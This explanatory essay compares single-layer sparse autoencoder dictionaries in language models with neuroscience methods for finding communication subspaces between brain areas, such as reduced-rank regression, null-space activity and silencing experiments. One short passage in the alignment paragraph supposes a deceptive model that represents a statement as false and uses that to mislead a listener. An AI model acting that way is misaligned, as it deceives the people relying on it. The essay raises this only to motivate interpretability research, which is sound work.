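# Whether cross-layer prediction reveals computation that single-layer feature dictionaries cannot capture

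## What is a single-layer feature dictionary, and what could it fail to capture?

A single-layer feature dictionary is a long list of activity patterns that occur in one layer of a neural network. Adding a few of these patterns together, in the right amounts, approximately reproduces the layer's activity on a given input. Researchers build these dictionaries for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because a layer's raw activity is only a column of unlabelled numbers. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The standard dictionary, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), deals with one layer at a time. Neuroscientists who record from two connected brain areas often ask which part of one area's activity predicts the other's, and they call the few predictive dimensions a communication subspace.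 Whether asking this about a language model's layers would reveal anything a dictionary leaves out depends on what a layer contains and how the dictionary represents it.

### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Its values at one layer and position are called an activation, which consists of a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

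Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head compares the current position with itself and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds to the current vector a weighted mix of what it picked up. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on every position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix into a much wider space, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry there, and multiplies the result back down to the width of the stream. The entries in the wide space are the block's neurons. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer n as

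h′ₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁)

hₙ = h′ₙ + MLPₙ(h′ₙ)

where hₙ stands for the residual streams at all positions after layer n. Putting each layer's equation into the next shows that hₙ is just the embeddings plus every attention and MLP output so far. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at each position into scores for the possible next tokens.

Interpretability researchers say that a block "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by its input weights, and "writes to" it when it adds its output. Whatever a block writes stays in the sum until a later block cancels it, so blocks many layers apart can pass information to each other. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by about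 100 to 1, and anything they pass on has to share those dimensions.

### Features and superposition

There is no reason to expect each number in the residual stream to represent one thing, because one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. MLP neurons are more likely to represent one thing each, since the nonlinear function acts on them one by one, but most of them don't either. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

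Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space. A feature, in the usual sense, is a property of the input or of the model's reasoning that the model represents as one of these directions. When a passage is in French, for example, the activation shifts along the "French" direction. An early example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". It is still unclear how widely this account holds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) finds good support for the claim that models represent some concepts as directions, and cites work showing that the stronger claim, that models represent all concepts this way, is false for some models.

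If features are directions, a model can store more of them than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other, but when each feature was rarely active, it stored all five.

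*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out a simple case that shows why rarity helps. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The first feature is read as present when h is positive, and the second when h is negative. This readout fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, both are present with probability p², and the readout's R-squared (the share of a feature's variance that it accounts for) is 1 − p/(1 − p). For features present 1% of the time, this is about 0.99. A purely linear readout of h cannot exceed 0.5, however rare the features are.

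The same method works for three directions in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. But if all three features are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, so no decoder could distinguish this from no features being active.

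### The sparse autoencoder

Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so they cannot list features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder can. It is a small separate network that learns from activations collected from a finished language model, whose own weights stay as they are. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, write it as

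z = S(ReLU(Eᵀx + b))

x̂ = Dz + b′

Here x is one activation, a vector of d numbers. The encoder E has one column for each dictionary entry, with many more than d columns in total. Eᵀx gives each entry a score, the dot product of its column with x, and the bias b shifts the scores. ReLU sets negative scores to zero. S then keeps only some of the remaining scores. The TopK version keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so a complicated token can use more entries than a simple one. The result is z, a long vector of mostly zeros. The columns of the decoder D are the dictionary. Each is a direction in the original activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these columns weighted by z, plus a constant b′.

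Training adjusts the two matrices and the two biases to make a loss small. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives the two usual choices. The older one leaves out S and uses

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the entries of z multiplied by λ, so every active entry increases the loss. TopK uses only the squared distance, since k already fixes how many entries may be active. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of entries active at once.

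Without a sparsity requirement, infinitely many combinations of dictionary entries would fit the same activation vector, because there are thousands of unknowns and only a few hundred numbers to determine them. Requiring that only a few entries be active can single out one combination. Finding the sparsest fit exactly is computationally intractable in general, and Bricken and colleagues used the simple encoder above partly because a more powerful search might find features that the model itself cannot access. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, and focused on a dictionary with 4,096 entries.

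Dictionaries have since grown much larger. Shi and colleagues list one with 16 million entries for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though roughly 12 million of those 34 million were ever in use. Researchers choose a dictionary's size, so it is not a count of the features in the model. Many researchers call a dictionary entry a "latent" and reserve "feature" for what the model uses, because a given latent may or may not match a feature.

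The loss concerns only x, the activation at the chosen layer, and does not include what later layers do with x. Bricken and colleagues note this and count it as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the model's output then serves as an independent check on whether the latent is real.

### What "cannot capture" can mean

Go back to the equations for a layer. Given hₙ at every position and the weights, one can compute hₙ₊₁, then hₙ₊₂, and so on up to the scores for the next token. Later layers get no input from anywhere else. So if some fact about the text can be worked out from layer 20, it can also be worked out from layer 10, if only by running layers 11 to 20. Later layers cannot hold information about the input that layer 10 lacks. (They can lose some of it.)

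That argument depends on having the layer's vectors at every position. In the text "The capital of France is", the layer 10 vector over "is" may contain no information about France, and an attention head in layer 15 may then copy that information from the vector over "France". A sparse autoencoder processes one position at a time, so anyone who looks only at "is" will see the information first appear at layer 15, though it was already in layer 10, one position to the left. The argument also covers only a single pass over a fixed text. When the model generates another token, the early layers at the new position attend to the early layers at the old ones, and layer 10 may not have preserved everything in those early layers.

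Any failure must therefore come from the dictionary rather than from information missing in the layer. This could happen in three ways. The dictionary may omit directions that vary little but matter to later computation. Several layers may build a feature in pieces that are faint in each layer. Or the dictionary may list what a layer represents without describing the operation that turns one representation into another.

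A single-layer dictionary can reconstruct activations with little squared error and still miss what the next layer uses, because squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose a layer's activations vary along two directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second. A dictionary that reconstructs the first exactly and drops the second has an R-squared of 0.99. But if the next layer's weights multiply the first direction by zero and the second by ten, that layer uses only the direction the dictionary dropped.

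Real dictionaries do misallocate latents in this way, at least by giving too many to a high-variance direction that matters little. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while a variant trained to preserve the model's output and its later activations used two. Replacing values along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the output after the first token, so nearly all of the 593 latents described something with little effect on the output. The experiment doesn't show that the dictionary missed an important low-variance direction, though a dictionary of fixed size that uses too many latents in one place has fewer left for others.

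A single-layer feature dictionary can lose information that the model needs. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. This figure doesn't show whether the dictionary missed directions with small activations entirely or made small errors in directions with large ones. Either way, the problem comes from the training target, and a different target could fix it. An obvious option is to predict a later layer from an earlier one, because this ranks directions by what they predict downstream.

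Suppose six layers each add a sixth of a feature's full strength along the same direction. A dictionary trained on what any one layer adds would receive only a sixth of that strength, which interference from overlapping features could easily hide. A dictionary trained on the residual stream after the sixth layer would find the complete feature but not show how the layers built it. Researchers call this joint construction cross-layer superposition, and they designed crosscoders, dictionaries whose latents read from and write to several layers at once, partly to deal with it. It is unclear how common cross-layer superposition is. Shi and colleagues note that when a feature's strength grows from layer to layer, a single layer may have formed the feature and later layers amplified it.

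A single-layer dictionary can miss the operations that later layers perform on its features. For example, two networks could be identical up to layer 10, where both have one latent for "the user is asking about medicine" and another for "the user seems to be a child". The later layers of one network produce a refusal only when both latents are active, while those of the other do so when either is active. Given the same texts, the two networks produce the same activations at layer 10 and therefore the same dictionary. Even a dictionary that listed every feature without error could not distinguish them. Sharkey and colleagues make the general point that dictionary learning decomposes the activations going into and coming out of a network's mechanisms but does not describe the mechanisms themselves.

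Researchers with access to the model's weights can still train a second dictionary at layer 20 and work out which latents in layer 10 drive which latents there. This is laborious because the path between two latents runs through the nonlinear function in the MLP blocks, so, as Shi and colleagues explain, the strength of the connection changes with the input. The resulting explanation also rests on the relation between the two layers, which the dictionary for layer 10 did not supply.

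Failing to capture operations matters most for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, because a goal or an intention might be a way the model uses information, with no feature of its own. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one could both represent that a statement is false and that the listener would believe it, and differ only in what their later layers do with that information.

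## How do neuroscientists predict one brain area from another, and what did they find?

A recording from a single brain area can show what its neurons represent, but not which parts of their activity affect other areas. Semedo and colleagues therefore recorded from two visual areas of macaque monkeys at once for *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace* (2019). Semedo's doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain* (2018), gives the fullest account of the study.

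### Recording from two areas at once

The two areas are V1, the primary visual cortex, and V2, which gets most of its input from V1 and sends many connections back. The recordings came from three anaesthetised macaques, with 88 to 159 neurons per session in V1 (113 on average) and 24 to 37 in V2 (29 on average). The experimenters targeted the layers of V1 that send output to V2 and the layers of V2 that receive it, and chose neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field, to make it likely that the recorded neurons influenced each other.

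A screen in front of the animals showed drifting stripes, called gratings, at eight orientations, 400 times each. For every presentation, Semedo counted each neuron's spikes in ten consecutive windows of 100 milliseconds. This gave 4,000 pairs of activity vectors per orientation, each pair with one vector for V1 and one for V2. Five sessions with eight orientations each made 40 data sets.

Two areas that respond to the same grating will have correlated activity even if no signal passes between them. Semedo therefore subtracted each neuron's average response to that grating at each moment of the presentation, leaving how much more or less than usual the neuron fired that time. When Semedo paired V1 activity from one presentation with V2 activity from another, V1 no longer predicted V2 at all, so the relation was specific to single presentations. Subtracting the average also makes a linear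 method more defensible, because although V2 probably responds nonlinearly to its input, a straight line can approximate a curve for small departures from a fixed point.

A low number of predictive dimensions means little without a comparison, so Semedo set aside some of the V1 neurons as a second target, matched to the V2 neurons in number and firing rate (22 neurons on average). Semedo used the remaining V1 neurons to predict both targets, repeated this 25 times with different random selections, and averaged the results.

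### Reduced-rank regression

Let X be a matrix with one row for each time window and one column for each source neuron, and let Y be the same for the target neurons. Ordinary linear regression predicts Y as XW, where each column of W contains the weights for one target neuron. Those weights define a direction in the source's activity space, and moving along it changes the prediction for that neuron. If these directions together span the whole space, every change in the source's activity changes at least one prediction. But if they all lie in one plane, only two dimensions of the source's activity affect the predictions, however many neurons each area has.

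Reduced-rank regression finds the best linear prediction that uses at most r dimensions of the source. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, set it out in three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary least-squares weights, Ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, and the prediction they give, Ŷ = XŴ.
2. Run a principal components analysis on Ŷ. This finds the directions along which the predictions vary most. Put the top r of them into a matrix V.
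3. Project the weights onto those directions, which gives the final weights ŴVVᵀ.

These steps give the best answer because the squared error of any candidate W splits into two parts:

‖Y − XW‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XW‖²

The first term on the right is the error of unrestricted regression, which no choice of W can reduce. The second is the distance between the unrestricted and restricted predictions, and keeping the top r principal components of Ŷ minimizes it.

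Reduced-rank regression selects dimensions using the predictions rather than the weight matrix alone, because a large weight matters little if the source hardly varies in that direction. In Wu and Pillow's example, the first of two source dimensions has twice the weight of the second but only a ninth of its variance. A dimension contributes its variance times its squared weight, so the first contributes 1 × 4 = 4 and the second contributes 9 × 1 = 9. Reduced-rank regression therefore keeps the second dimension, despite its smaller weight.

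The columns of ŴV are the predictive dimensions of the source, and they span the communication subspace. Directions orthogonal to all of them are private dimensions, because activity can vary along them without changing the prediction for any target neuron.

Researchers choose r by fitting the weights on part of the data and testing them on the rest. Accuracy on the test data rises as r grows, then levels off or falls once the extra dimensions fit only noise. Semedo chose the smallest r whose accuracy was within one standard error of the best.

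An example with two source neurons shows how this differs from principal components analysis. Suppose their activities, x₁ and x₂, are uncorrelated, with a variance of 100 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The only target neuron has activity

y₁ = x₂ + noise

where the noise also has a variance of 1. Principal components analysis uses only the source. Its first component is x₁, which holds 100/101, or 99%, of the source's variance and predicts nothing about the target. Least squares gives x₁ a weight of 0 and x₂ a weight of 1. The target's variance is 2, half of it from x₂, so R-squared is 0.5. No prediction from the source could do better, because the other half is noise. Here x₂ is the predictive dimension and x₁ is private.

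Canonical correlation analysis, another common method, looks for one direction in each area such that activity along the two is as strongly correlated as possible. With a single target neuron it would also pick x₂. Now add a second target neuron,

y₂ = x₁ + noise

with a noise variance of 300. The source neuron x₁ accounts for only a quarter of this target's variance, but that quarter is 100 units, while x₂ accounts for 1 unit of variance in y₁. If it may use only one dimension, reduced-rank regression picks x₁, because it explains more variance in total. Canonical correlation analysis picks x₂, because its correlation with y₁ is about 0.71 and the correlation of x₁ with y₂ is only 0.5.

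So reduced-rank regression still favours large variance, but in the target rather than the source, which means a few very active target neurons could dominate the result. Semedo rescaled every neuron to the same variance to check for this, and got similar results.

### A few dimensions of V1 are enough to predict V2

The V1 population predicted 15.2% of the variance in V2's fluctuations and 12.9% of the variance in the held-out V1 neurons. Individual V1 neurons predicted little more than 1% in either case. Prediction accuracy was limited because much of a neuron's firing is random and the electrodes picked up only a small fraction of the neurons that send signals to V2. Semedo simulated each limitation separately, using areas with a purely linear connection, and either one alone reduced accuracy to roughly 15%.

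V1 activity predicted V2 about as well as it predicted held-out V1 neurons, but with fewer dimensions. Across the 40 data sets, matching the full regression took an average of 2.2 dimensions of V1 activity for V2 and 3.5 for the held-out V1 neurons.

V2's own activity has more dimensions than that of the held-out V1 neurons, so simpler activity does not explain why V2 needed fewer predictive dimensions. It could have: if all the recorded V2 neurons fired identically, one dimension would predict all of them. Semedo measured the dimensions with factor analysis, which resembles principal components analysis but ignores fluctuations that affect only one neuron, and found 5.0 in V2 and 3.7 in the held-out V1 neurons. Predicting the held-out neurons took about as many dimensions as their own activity had, while predicting V2 took fewer than half as many as its activity had.

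Another possible explanation was a physical bottleneck, because only some V1 neurons connect to V2. Semedo simulated 10,000 source neurons, of which only 5% were connected to the target. The estimated number of predictive dimensions was 15.6, almost the same as the 15.2 estimated when every source neuron was connected. Neurons in one area fluctuate together, so a neuron that isn't connected to the target can still predict it. The estimate fell sharply only when the connection weights were combinations of a few basic patterns. With five patterns, it was 4.6.

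The estimate of 2.2 dimensions depends on the amount of data and the fitting method, so it doesn't count the channels between the areas. With 100 presentations per grating instead of 400, the method found only one dimension for either target. Wu and Pillow reanalysed one session with 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons and got the best predictions with four dimensions. When they added a penalty on large weights to reduce the fitting of noise, accuracy kept improving up to seven dimensions. The difference between the two targets is more secure than either number, and it grew as Semedo used more presentations.

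Wu and Pillow also point out that a few dimensions for each stimulus could add up to many across all stimuli. They did add up to some extent when Semedo fitted all eight orientations together, and predicting V2 took 5.2 dimensions. But V2's own activity then had 9.6 dimensions, and predicting the held-out V1 neurons took 9.7, so V2 still used only part of what was available. Eight gratings are a tiny sample of what an animal sees. Semedo found the same pattern with a natural film, though in only one monkey and with only 18 V2 units (single neurons or small clusters of them).

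Anaesthesia could also have simplified the interaction. In two awake monkeys, Semedo predicted V4, a later visual area, from V1 and again found fewer dimensions than for held-out V1 neurons, but the averages were only 0.66 and 1.04. These recordings had far fewer neurons, and when Semedo cut the V1–V2 data down to a similar size, the difference also shrank, with averages of 1.16 and 1.44. The awake data are consistent with the main result but add little support for it.

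### They are not the dimensions in which V1 varies most

Semedo also tested whether the predictive dimensions were simply V1's largest fluctuations, in which case V2 would follow most of what happens in V1 and miss only minor variations. Semedo ranked the dimensions of V1 by how much of the neurons' shared fluctuation each one captured, and predicted the targets from the top-ranked ones. These dominant dimensions predicted the held-out V1 neurons nearly as well as the same number of predictive dimensions did. They were worse at predicting V2, and it almost always took more of them to reach the same accuracy.

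Semedo also removed every dimension of V1 activity that predicted V2. As expected, this reduced the prediction of V2 to zero, but it left 31% of the original accuracy for held-out V1 neurons. When Semedo instead removed the same number of dimensions, choosing those that best predicted held-out V1 neurons, only 6% of that accuracy remained. So V1 neurons share some activity that does not predict V2, at least linearly. Some of this activity did not predict V2 for any of the eight gratings, since 18% of the accuracy for held-out V1 neurons remained after Semedo removed every dimension that predicted V2 for at least one grating.

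The result depended on which V2 neurons the electrodes reached. In five further sessions, the V1 and V2 neurons responded to parts of the visual field several degrees apart, so they were less likely to be directly connected. V1 predicted only 6% of V2's variance in these sessions, usually through a single dimension, and V1's dominant dimensions predicted V2 as well as the predictive ones did. This suggests that the original mismatch comes from the connection between the areas rather than from the method, since the method would presumably have produced the same mismatch here.

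These results concern fluctuations around the average response, though the average response arguably carries the information about the picture. The dimensions useful for predicting the two overlap. Semedo used the dimensions found from the fluctuations to predict V2's complete activity, including the average response. These dimensions achieved 85% of the accuracy of dimensions fitted to the complete activity, while random dimensions achieved 16%.

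A method that ranks V1's activity by variance would therefore describe how V1's neurons relate to each other quite well, but would be worse at identifying the activity that matters for V2. A single-layer dictionary trained on squared error could have the same weakness if a language model's layers resemble these brain areas. Finding out whether they do requires measurements on language models.

Semedo and colleagues propose that communication subspaces let the brain route signals selectively. If two areas, A and B, both receive input from V1 but respond to different planes in its activity space, V1 can send a signal to B alone by changing its activity in a direction that affects B but not A, without any change in the connections. The study did not test whether animals do this. Wu and Pillow consider the name "communication subspace" misleading, because regression finds correlations, and showing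 that one area influences another takes an intervention, such as the brief silencing of one area in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* (Javadzadeh, 2022).

### Preparing a movement without making it

An earlier example of private dimensions comes from motor cortex, where they let the brain prepare a movement without starting it. Areas that drive movement become active well before the movement starts, while the muscles hardly change. The brain cannot disconnect the muscles while it prepares, because connections between neurons do not change much within milliseconds. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, found that preparatory activity stays mostly in dimensions that do not drive the muscles.

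Suppose a muscle's force depends on the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If one neuron speeds up by five spikes per second and the other slows down by five, the force stays the same. If both speed up by five, the muscle contracts. With many neurons and muscles, muscle activity is approximately Wn, where n is the vector of firing rates and W is a matrix of weights. Directions in which n can change without changing Wn are called "output-null", and directions that change Wn are called "output-potent". An output-null direction is a private dimension where the target is the muscles.

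Semedo notes that Kaufman and colleagues averaged activity over many repetitions of a movement, while the study of V1 and V2 used the fluctuations from one presentation to the next. The motor study also differs in comparing the same neurons at two stages of a task. It shows that activity can start in private dimensions and later move into ones that drive the output.

Private dimensions can therefore be important. The review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) describes output-null activity as essential to the overall computation even though it does not drive movement directly. Keeping only the dimensions that predict current muscle activity would discard the preparatory activity. Any method that measures the importance of activity by its immediate effect on the next stage could also miss activity that matters later.

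It is also hard to tell from ordinary measurements how much of an area's activity is private. In *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model*, Thivierge and Pilzak (2022) simulated a sending area and a receiving area, and varied the share of activity patterns that were null, meaning they had no effect on the receiver, from 1% to 100%. This share had no detectable relation to average firing rate, pairwise correlation between neurons or connection strength. They also applied their own measure to V1 and V2, and found that most patterns in V1 were null with respect to V2. But they analysed 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons, the same numbers as in the session that Wu and Pillow used, so this result probably comes from the same data and is not independent confirmation.

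### The direction of signals, and attention

V1 and V2 have connections in both directions, so a dimension of V1 that predicts V2 might reflect signals V1 sends or signals it receives. The 100-millisecond windows of the 2019 study were too long to separate the two. In *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity patterns* (2022), Semedo, Jasper and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis with a time shift between the areas. If V1's activity correlates best with V2's activity slightly later, V1 is leading, which suggests feedforward signalling, while a stronger correlation with V2's earlier activity suggests feedback.

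Shortly after a grating appeared, V1 led V2 by two or three milliseconds. After the grating was removed, V2 tended to lead, with a broad peak at around 15 milliseconds in one example session. In two awake monkeys, V1 led V4 by about 25 milliseconds soon after the grating appeared, and V4 began to lead while the grating was still on the screen. When the V1 and V2 neurons responded to different parts of the visual field, the sharp early peak disappeared but the later shift towards feedback remained. This fits the anatomy, because feedback connections are less spatially precise than feedforward ones.

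The V1 activity patterns that correlated best with the other area differed between the two periods. Semedo and colleagues suggest that feedforward and feedback signals use separate channels, which would let feedback reach V1 without directly disturbing what V1 sends on. In the V1–V2 recordings, however, the direction changed when a blank screen replaced the grating, and the new stimulus alone might alter which patterns correlate best. Between V1 and V4, the direction reversed while the grating was still showing, so the blank screen is less likely to explain the change in direction.

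An area might also send more or less information through the same subspace as circumstances change. Srinath, Ruff and Cohen tested this in *Attention improves information flow between neuronal populations without changing the communication subspace* (2021), while two monkeys shifted their attention. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and the superior colliculus, which helps control eye movements. Two moving patterns flashed on and off on a screen, and the monkeys had to look at whichever one changed direction. A cue correctly indicated which one would change 80% of the time. The monkeys detected 76.5% of medium-difficulty changes at the cued location and 51.8% at the other.

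The analysis used only responses from before the change, when the pattern shown to the recorded neurons was the same whether or not the monkey was attending to it. Activity in MT predicted activity in the superior colliculus better when the monkey attended to that pattern. In an example session with 26 MT units and 21 in the colliculus, two or three dimensions of MT activity predicted the colliculus as well as the full regression did in both conditions, and attention improved the prediction for any number of dimensions. Across the recordings, attention did not change the number of shared dimensions. Attention had a similar effect on prediction in a separate set of recordings, where activity in V1 predicted the activity of single MT neurons.

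The title's claim that the subspace does not change is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports, because two subspaces can have the same number of dimensions but point in different directions. Semedo had suggested that attention might bring a source area's activity into better alignment with a fixed subspace. This would improve the prediction without adding dimensions, so a constant number of dimensions is consistent with it. Srinath and colleagues found that neither changes in the number of dimensions within each area nor changes in the correlations between pairs of neurons accounted for the improvement.

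## When does predicting one area from another mislead?

Activity in one brain area can predict activity in another without affecting it, and an area can also drive another whose activity it barely predicts. Regression on recordings of natural activity cannot reliably distinguish these cases from ordinary communication. Researchers can distinguish them in simulations, where they set the connections themselves, and in experiments that switch an area on or off.

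### A third source can drive both areas

Suppose areas A and B have no connection, but a third area sends the same signal, z, to both. Each neuron's activity in A and B is z plus its own independent noise, and z and the noise each have a variance of 1. One neuron in A then accounts for 25% of the variance of a neuron in B. Averaging 100 neurons in A cancels most of their noise, and the average accounts for 49.5%, close to the limit of 50%. With enough data, reduced-rank regression would find a one-dimensional "communication subspace" and classify every other direction as private, even though switching off A would not change B.

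Predicting the target only from the source's past activity helps to exclude signals sent from the target back to the source, which Wu and Pillow also warn about, but it doesn't rule out a common input. If a common input z reaches A 20 milliseconds before B, A's past will predict B's future.

Semedo et al. subtracted the average response to each grating, which removed one common cause but not shared influences that vary from one presentation to the next. V1 activity was worse at predicting V2 neurons that responded to a different part of the visual field, which counts against an influence that affects the whole visual cortex equally. However, a third area with spatially precise connections to both V1 and V2 could still have contributed.

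In awake animals, a common cause can account for more of the activity two areas share than communication between them does. In *Dissecting the contribution of corticocortical projections to shared cortical variability*, Oude Lohuis (2026) recorded from several visual areas in mice, including V1 and the posteromedial area (PM), and used a fluorescent label to mark the V1 neurons that project to PM and the PM neurons that project back. Most of the shared activity reflected the animals' behaviour. Labelled neurons accounted for more of the activity in their target area than their unlabelled neighbours did. Removing behaviour-related activity made this difference clearer but the overall predictions worse, so prediction accuracy was a poor guide to how much the direct connections contributed.

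Researchers can subtract a common cause only if they have measured it. *BRAID* (2025), which presents a method for separating an area's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs, notes that nobody can measure every input to a brain area. Researchers can infer the missing inputs from the recordings, but this adds no information because an inferred input is a function of the recorded activity.

Other methods rely on timing. The model in *Identifying interactions across brain areas while accounting for individual-neuron dynamics* (2025) assumes that the influence of one area on another varies faster than background changes in behaviour or internal state. This seems reasonable, but a fast signal from an unrecorded third area would presumably look like communication between the two recorded areas. The model can also miss real connections if its background component is too flexible and absorbs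 their effects.

### The receiver can hide a real connection

A poor prediction is weak evidence that two areas hardly communicate. In *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, Gozel and Doiron (2024) simulated a sender area that always drove a receiver area, and found conditions in which linear prediction was still poor.

Their sender and receiver each had 40,000 excitatory and 10,000 inhibitory neurons, arranged on a square grid, with nearby neurons more likely to connect. A separate layer of 2,500 randomly firing neurons excited the sender, and the sender excited the receiver. The receiver sent nothing back, and no third source drove both areas.

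Gozel and Doiron then changed the inhibition inside one area at a time, without altering the connections between areas. In the standard network, inhibition roughly balances excitation, so neurons fire irregularly and almost independently. Tripling the reach of the inhibitory connections upset this balance and produced spatial patterns of activity. Slowing inhibition, by raising its decay time from 8 to 24 milliseconds, produced patterns that travelled across the whole network. To measure communication, they sampled 50 neurons from the same patch of each area and applied reduced-rank regression to spike counts in 50-millisecond windows.

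Either change improved the prediction when made in the sender and worsened it when made in the receiver. With far-reaching inhibition, the average correlation between a sender neuron and a receiver neuron was 0.085 if the patterns arose in the sender and 0.006 if they arose in the receiver. The receiver's activity had few dimensions either way, so a recording from the receiver alone would not have shown where the patterns came from.

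The estimated number of predictive dimensions rose and fell with prediction accuracy, even though the wiring between the areas stayed the same. So a small number of predictive dimensions doesn't necessarily mean the connection is narrow. This is less of a problem for Semedo's result, because it compares two targets that V1 predicted about equally well.

Two further tests showed why prediction failed. One checked whether the response to two inputs together equalled the sum of the responses to each alone, as it must if the relation is linear. One input fired at 7 spikes per second in the upper half of the grid and 3 in the lower half, and the other had these rates reversed, so together they gave 10 everywhere. The neurons' firing rates differed from the linear expectation by an average of 5.3 spikes per second with far-reaching inhibition, but by only 1.1 with slow inhibition.

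The other test replayed the same sender spikes to the receiver twice, changing only the starting voltages of the receiver's excitatory neurons. With far-reaching inhibition, the same large-scale patterns appeared both times, though individual neurons spiked at different moments. With slow inhibition, even the large-scale patterns differed.

With far-reaching inhibition, the sender therefore still controlled the receiver's large-scale activity, but the relation was nonlinear. An extreme example is y = x², where y is the receiver's activity and x is the sender's, which varies symmetrically around zero. The sender completely determines the receiver, yet the best linear prediction has an R-squared of 0 because y is equally high for x = 2 and x = −2. A predictor that can use x² has an R-squared of 1.

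Slow inhibition left the relation close to linear but added activity that the receiver generated itself. This is more like y = x + n, where n is independent of x and has nine times its variance. No prediction of y from x can then have an R-squared above 0.1, so a more flexible predictor wouldn't help, even though the sender's effect on the receiver is real and perfectly regular.

How much this matters for real recordings depends on the area. Gozel and Doiron note that early sensory areas are probably mostly linear, which would make the problem smaller for V1 and V2, and they expect it to be worse in areas involved in cognition. Their simulated areas also had no feedback connections, which are abundant in real cortex.

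### Silencing one area while recording another

Silencing area A should change area B's activity if A affects B, but not if the two merely share an input. Javadzadeh and Hofer ran this test in mice, on V1 and the lateromedial area (LM), which is roughly the mouse equivalent of V2. They used light to activate inhibitory neurons in one area, which cut the firing of that area's other neurons by more than 90%, while they recorded from the second area.

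The mice saw one of two gratings for half a second and could lick a spout for a reward if it was the "go" stimulus. Each silencing lasted 150 milliseconds and began at one of eight times, about 65 milliseconds apart. Silencing V1 reduced firing in LM by a median of 33%, and about 55% of LM neurons changed significantly in at least one of the eight windows. Silencing LM affected about 47% of V1 neurons, but it raised firing in some and lowered it in others, so the median change was near zero.

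The set of affected neurons changed quickly. For each window, Javadzadeh and Hofer found the direction in the target area's activity space that best separated silenced trials from normal ones, and compared these directions across windows. For V1's influence on LM, the similarity between directions decayed with a time constant of about 120 milliseconds. LM's influence on V1 changed at the same rate during the unrewarded grating, but the time constant was about 15 milliseconds during the go stimulus. The 15-millisecond estimate is rough because it is much shorter than the gap between windows, but the direction had clearly changed substantially by the next window.

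A fixed linear connection would behave like this only if the source's activity changed just as fast, but the average activity patterns in both areas were much more stable, and so was the overall size of the influence. In a simulated data set where silencing had a constant effect on each neuron, the directions changed more slowly than in the real data. The connections presumably didn't rewire within a tenth of a second. Javadzadeh and Hofer suggest that local circuits or inputs from elsewhere made different target neurons responsive at different moments, which would be another nonlinear effect.

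This is good evidence against a channel that stays fixed from moment to moment, but it doesn't directly contradict Semedo's regression. Semedo's subspace consists of directions in the source area, while the silencing experiment measured directions in the target. Semedo also pooled activity over a full second, so the regression would have averaged over any faster changes. The mouse recordings did not distinguish the source neurons that project to the target from their neighbours, and the projecting neurons' activity might have varied faster.

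### Isolating the direct connection

Silencing an area removes everything it sends, including signals that reach the target through the thalamus or other parts of cortex. Vasile, Oude Lohuis and colleagues (2026), in *Direct cortical feedforward and feedback pathways differentially shape visual responses*, tried to isolate the direct connections between V1 and PM. Even when the mice kept still, average activity in the two areas was correlated at 0.44. They therefore measured the difference in activity between V1 neurons projecting to PM and nearby unlabelled V1 neurons. This difference had a correlation of only 0.11 with PM activity, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so most of the shared fluctuation was gone.

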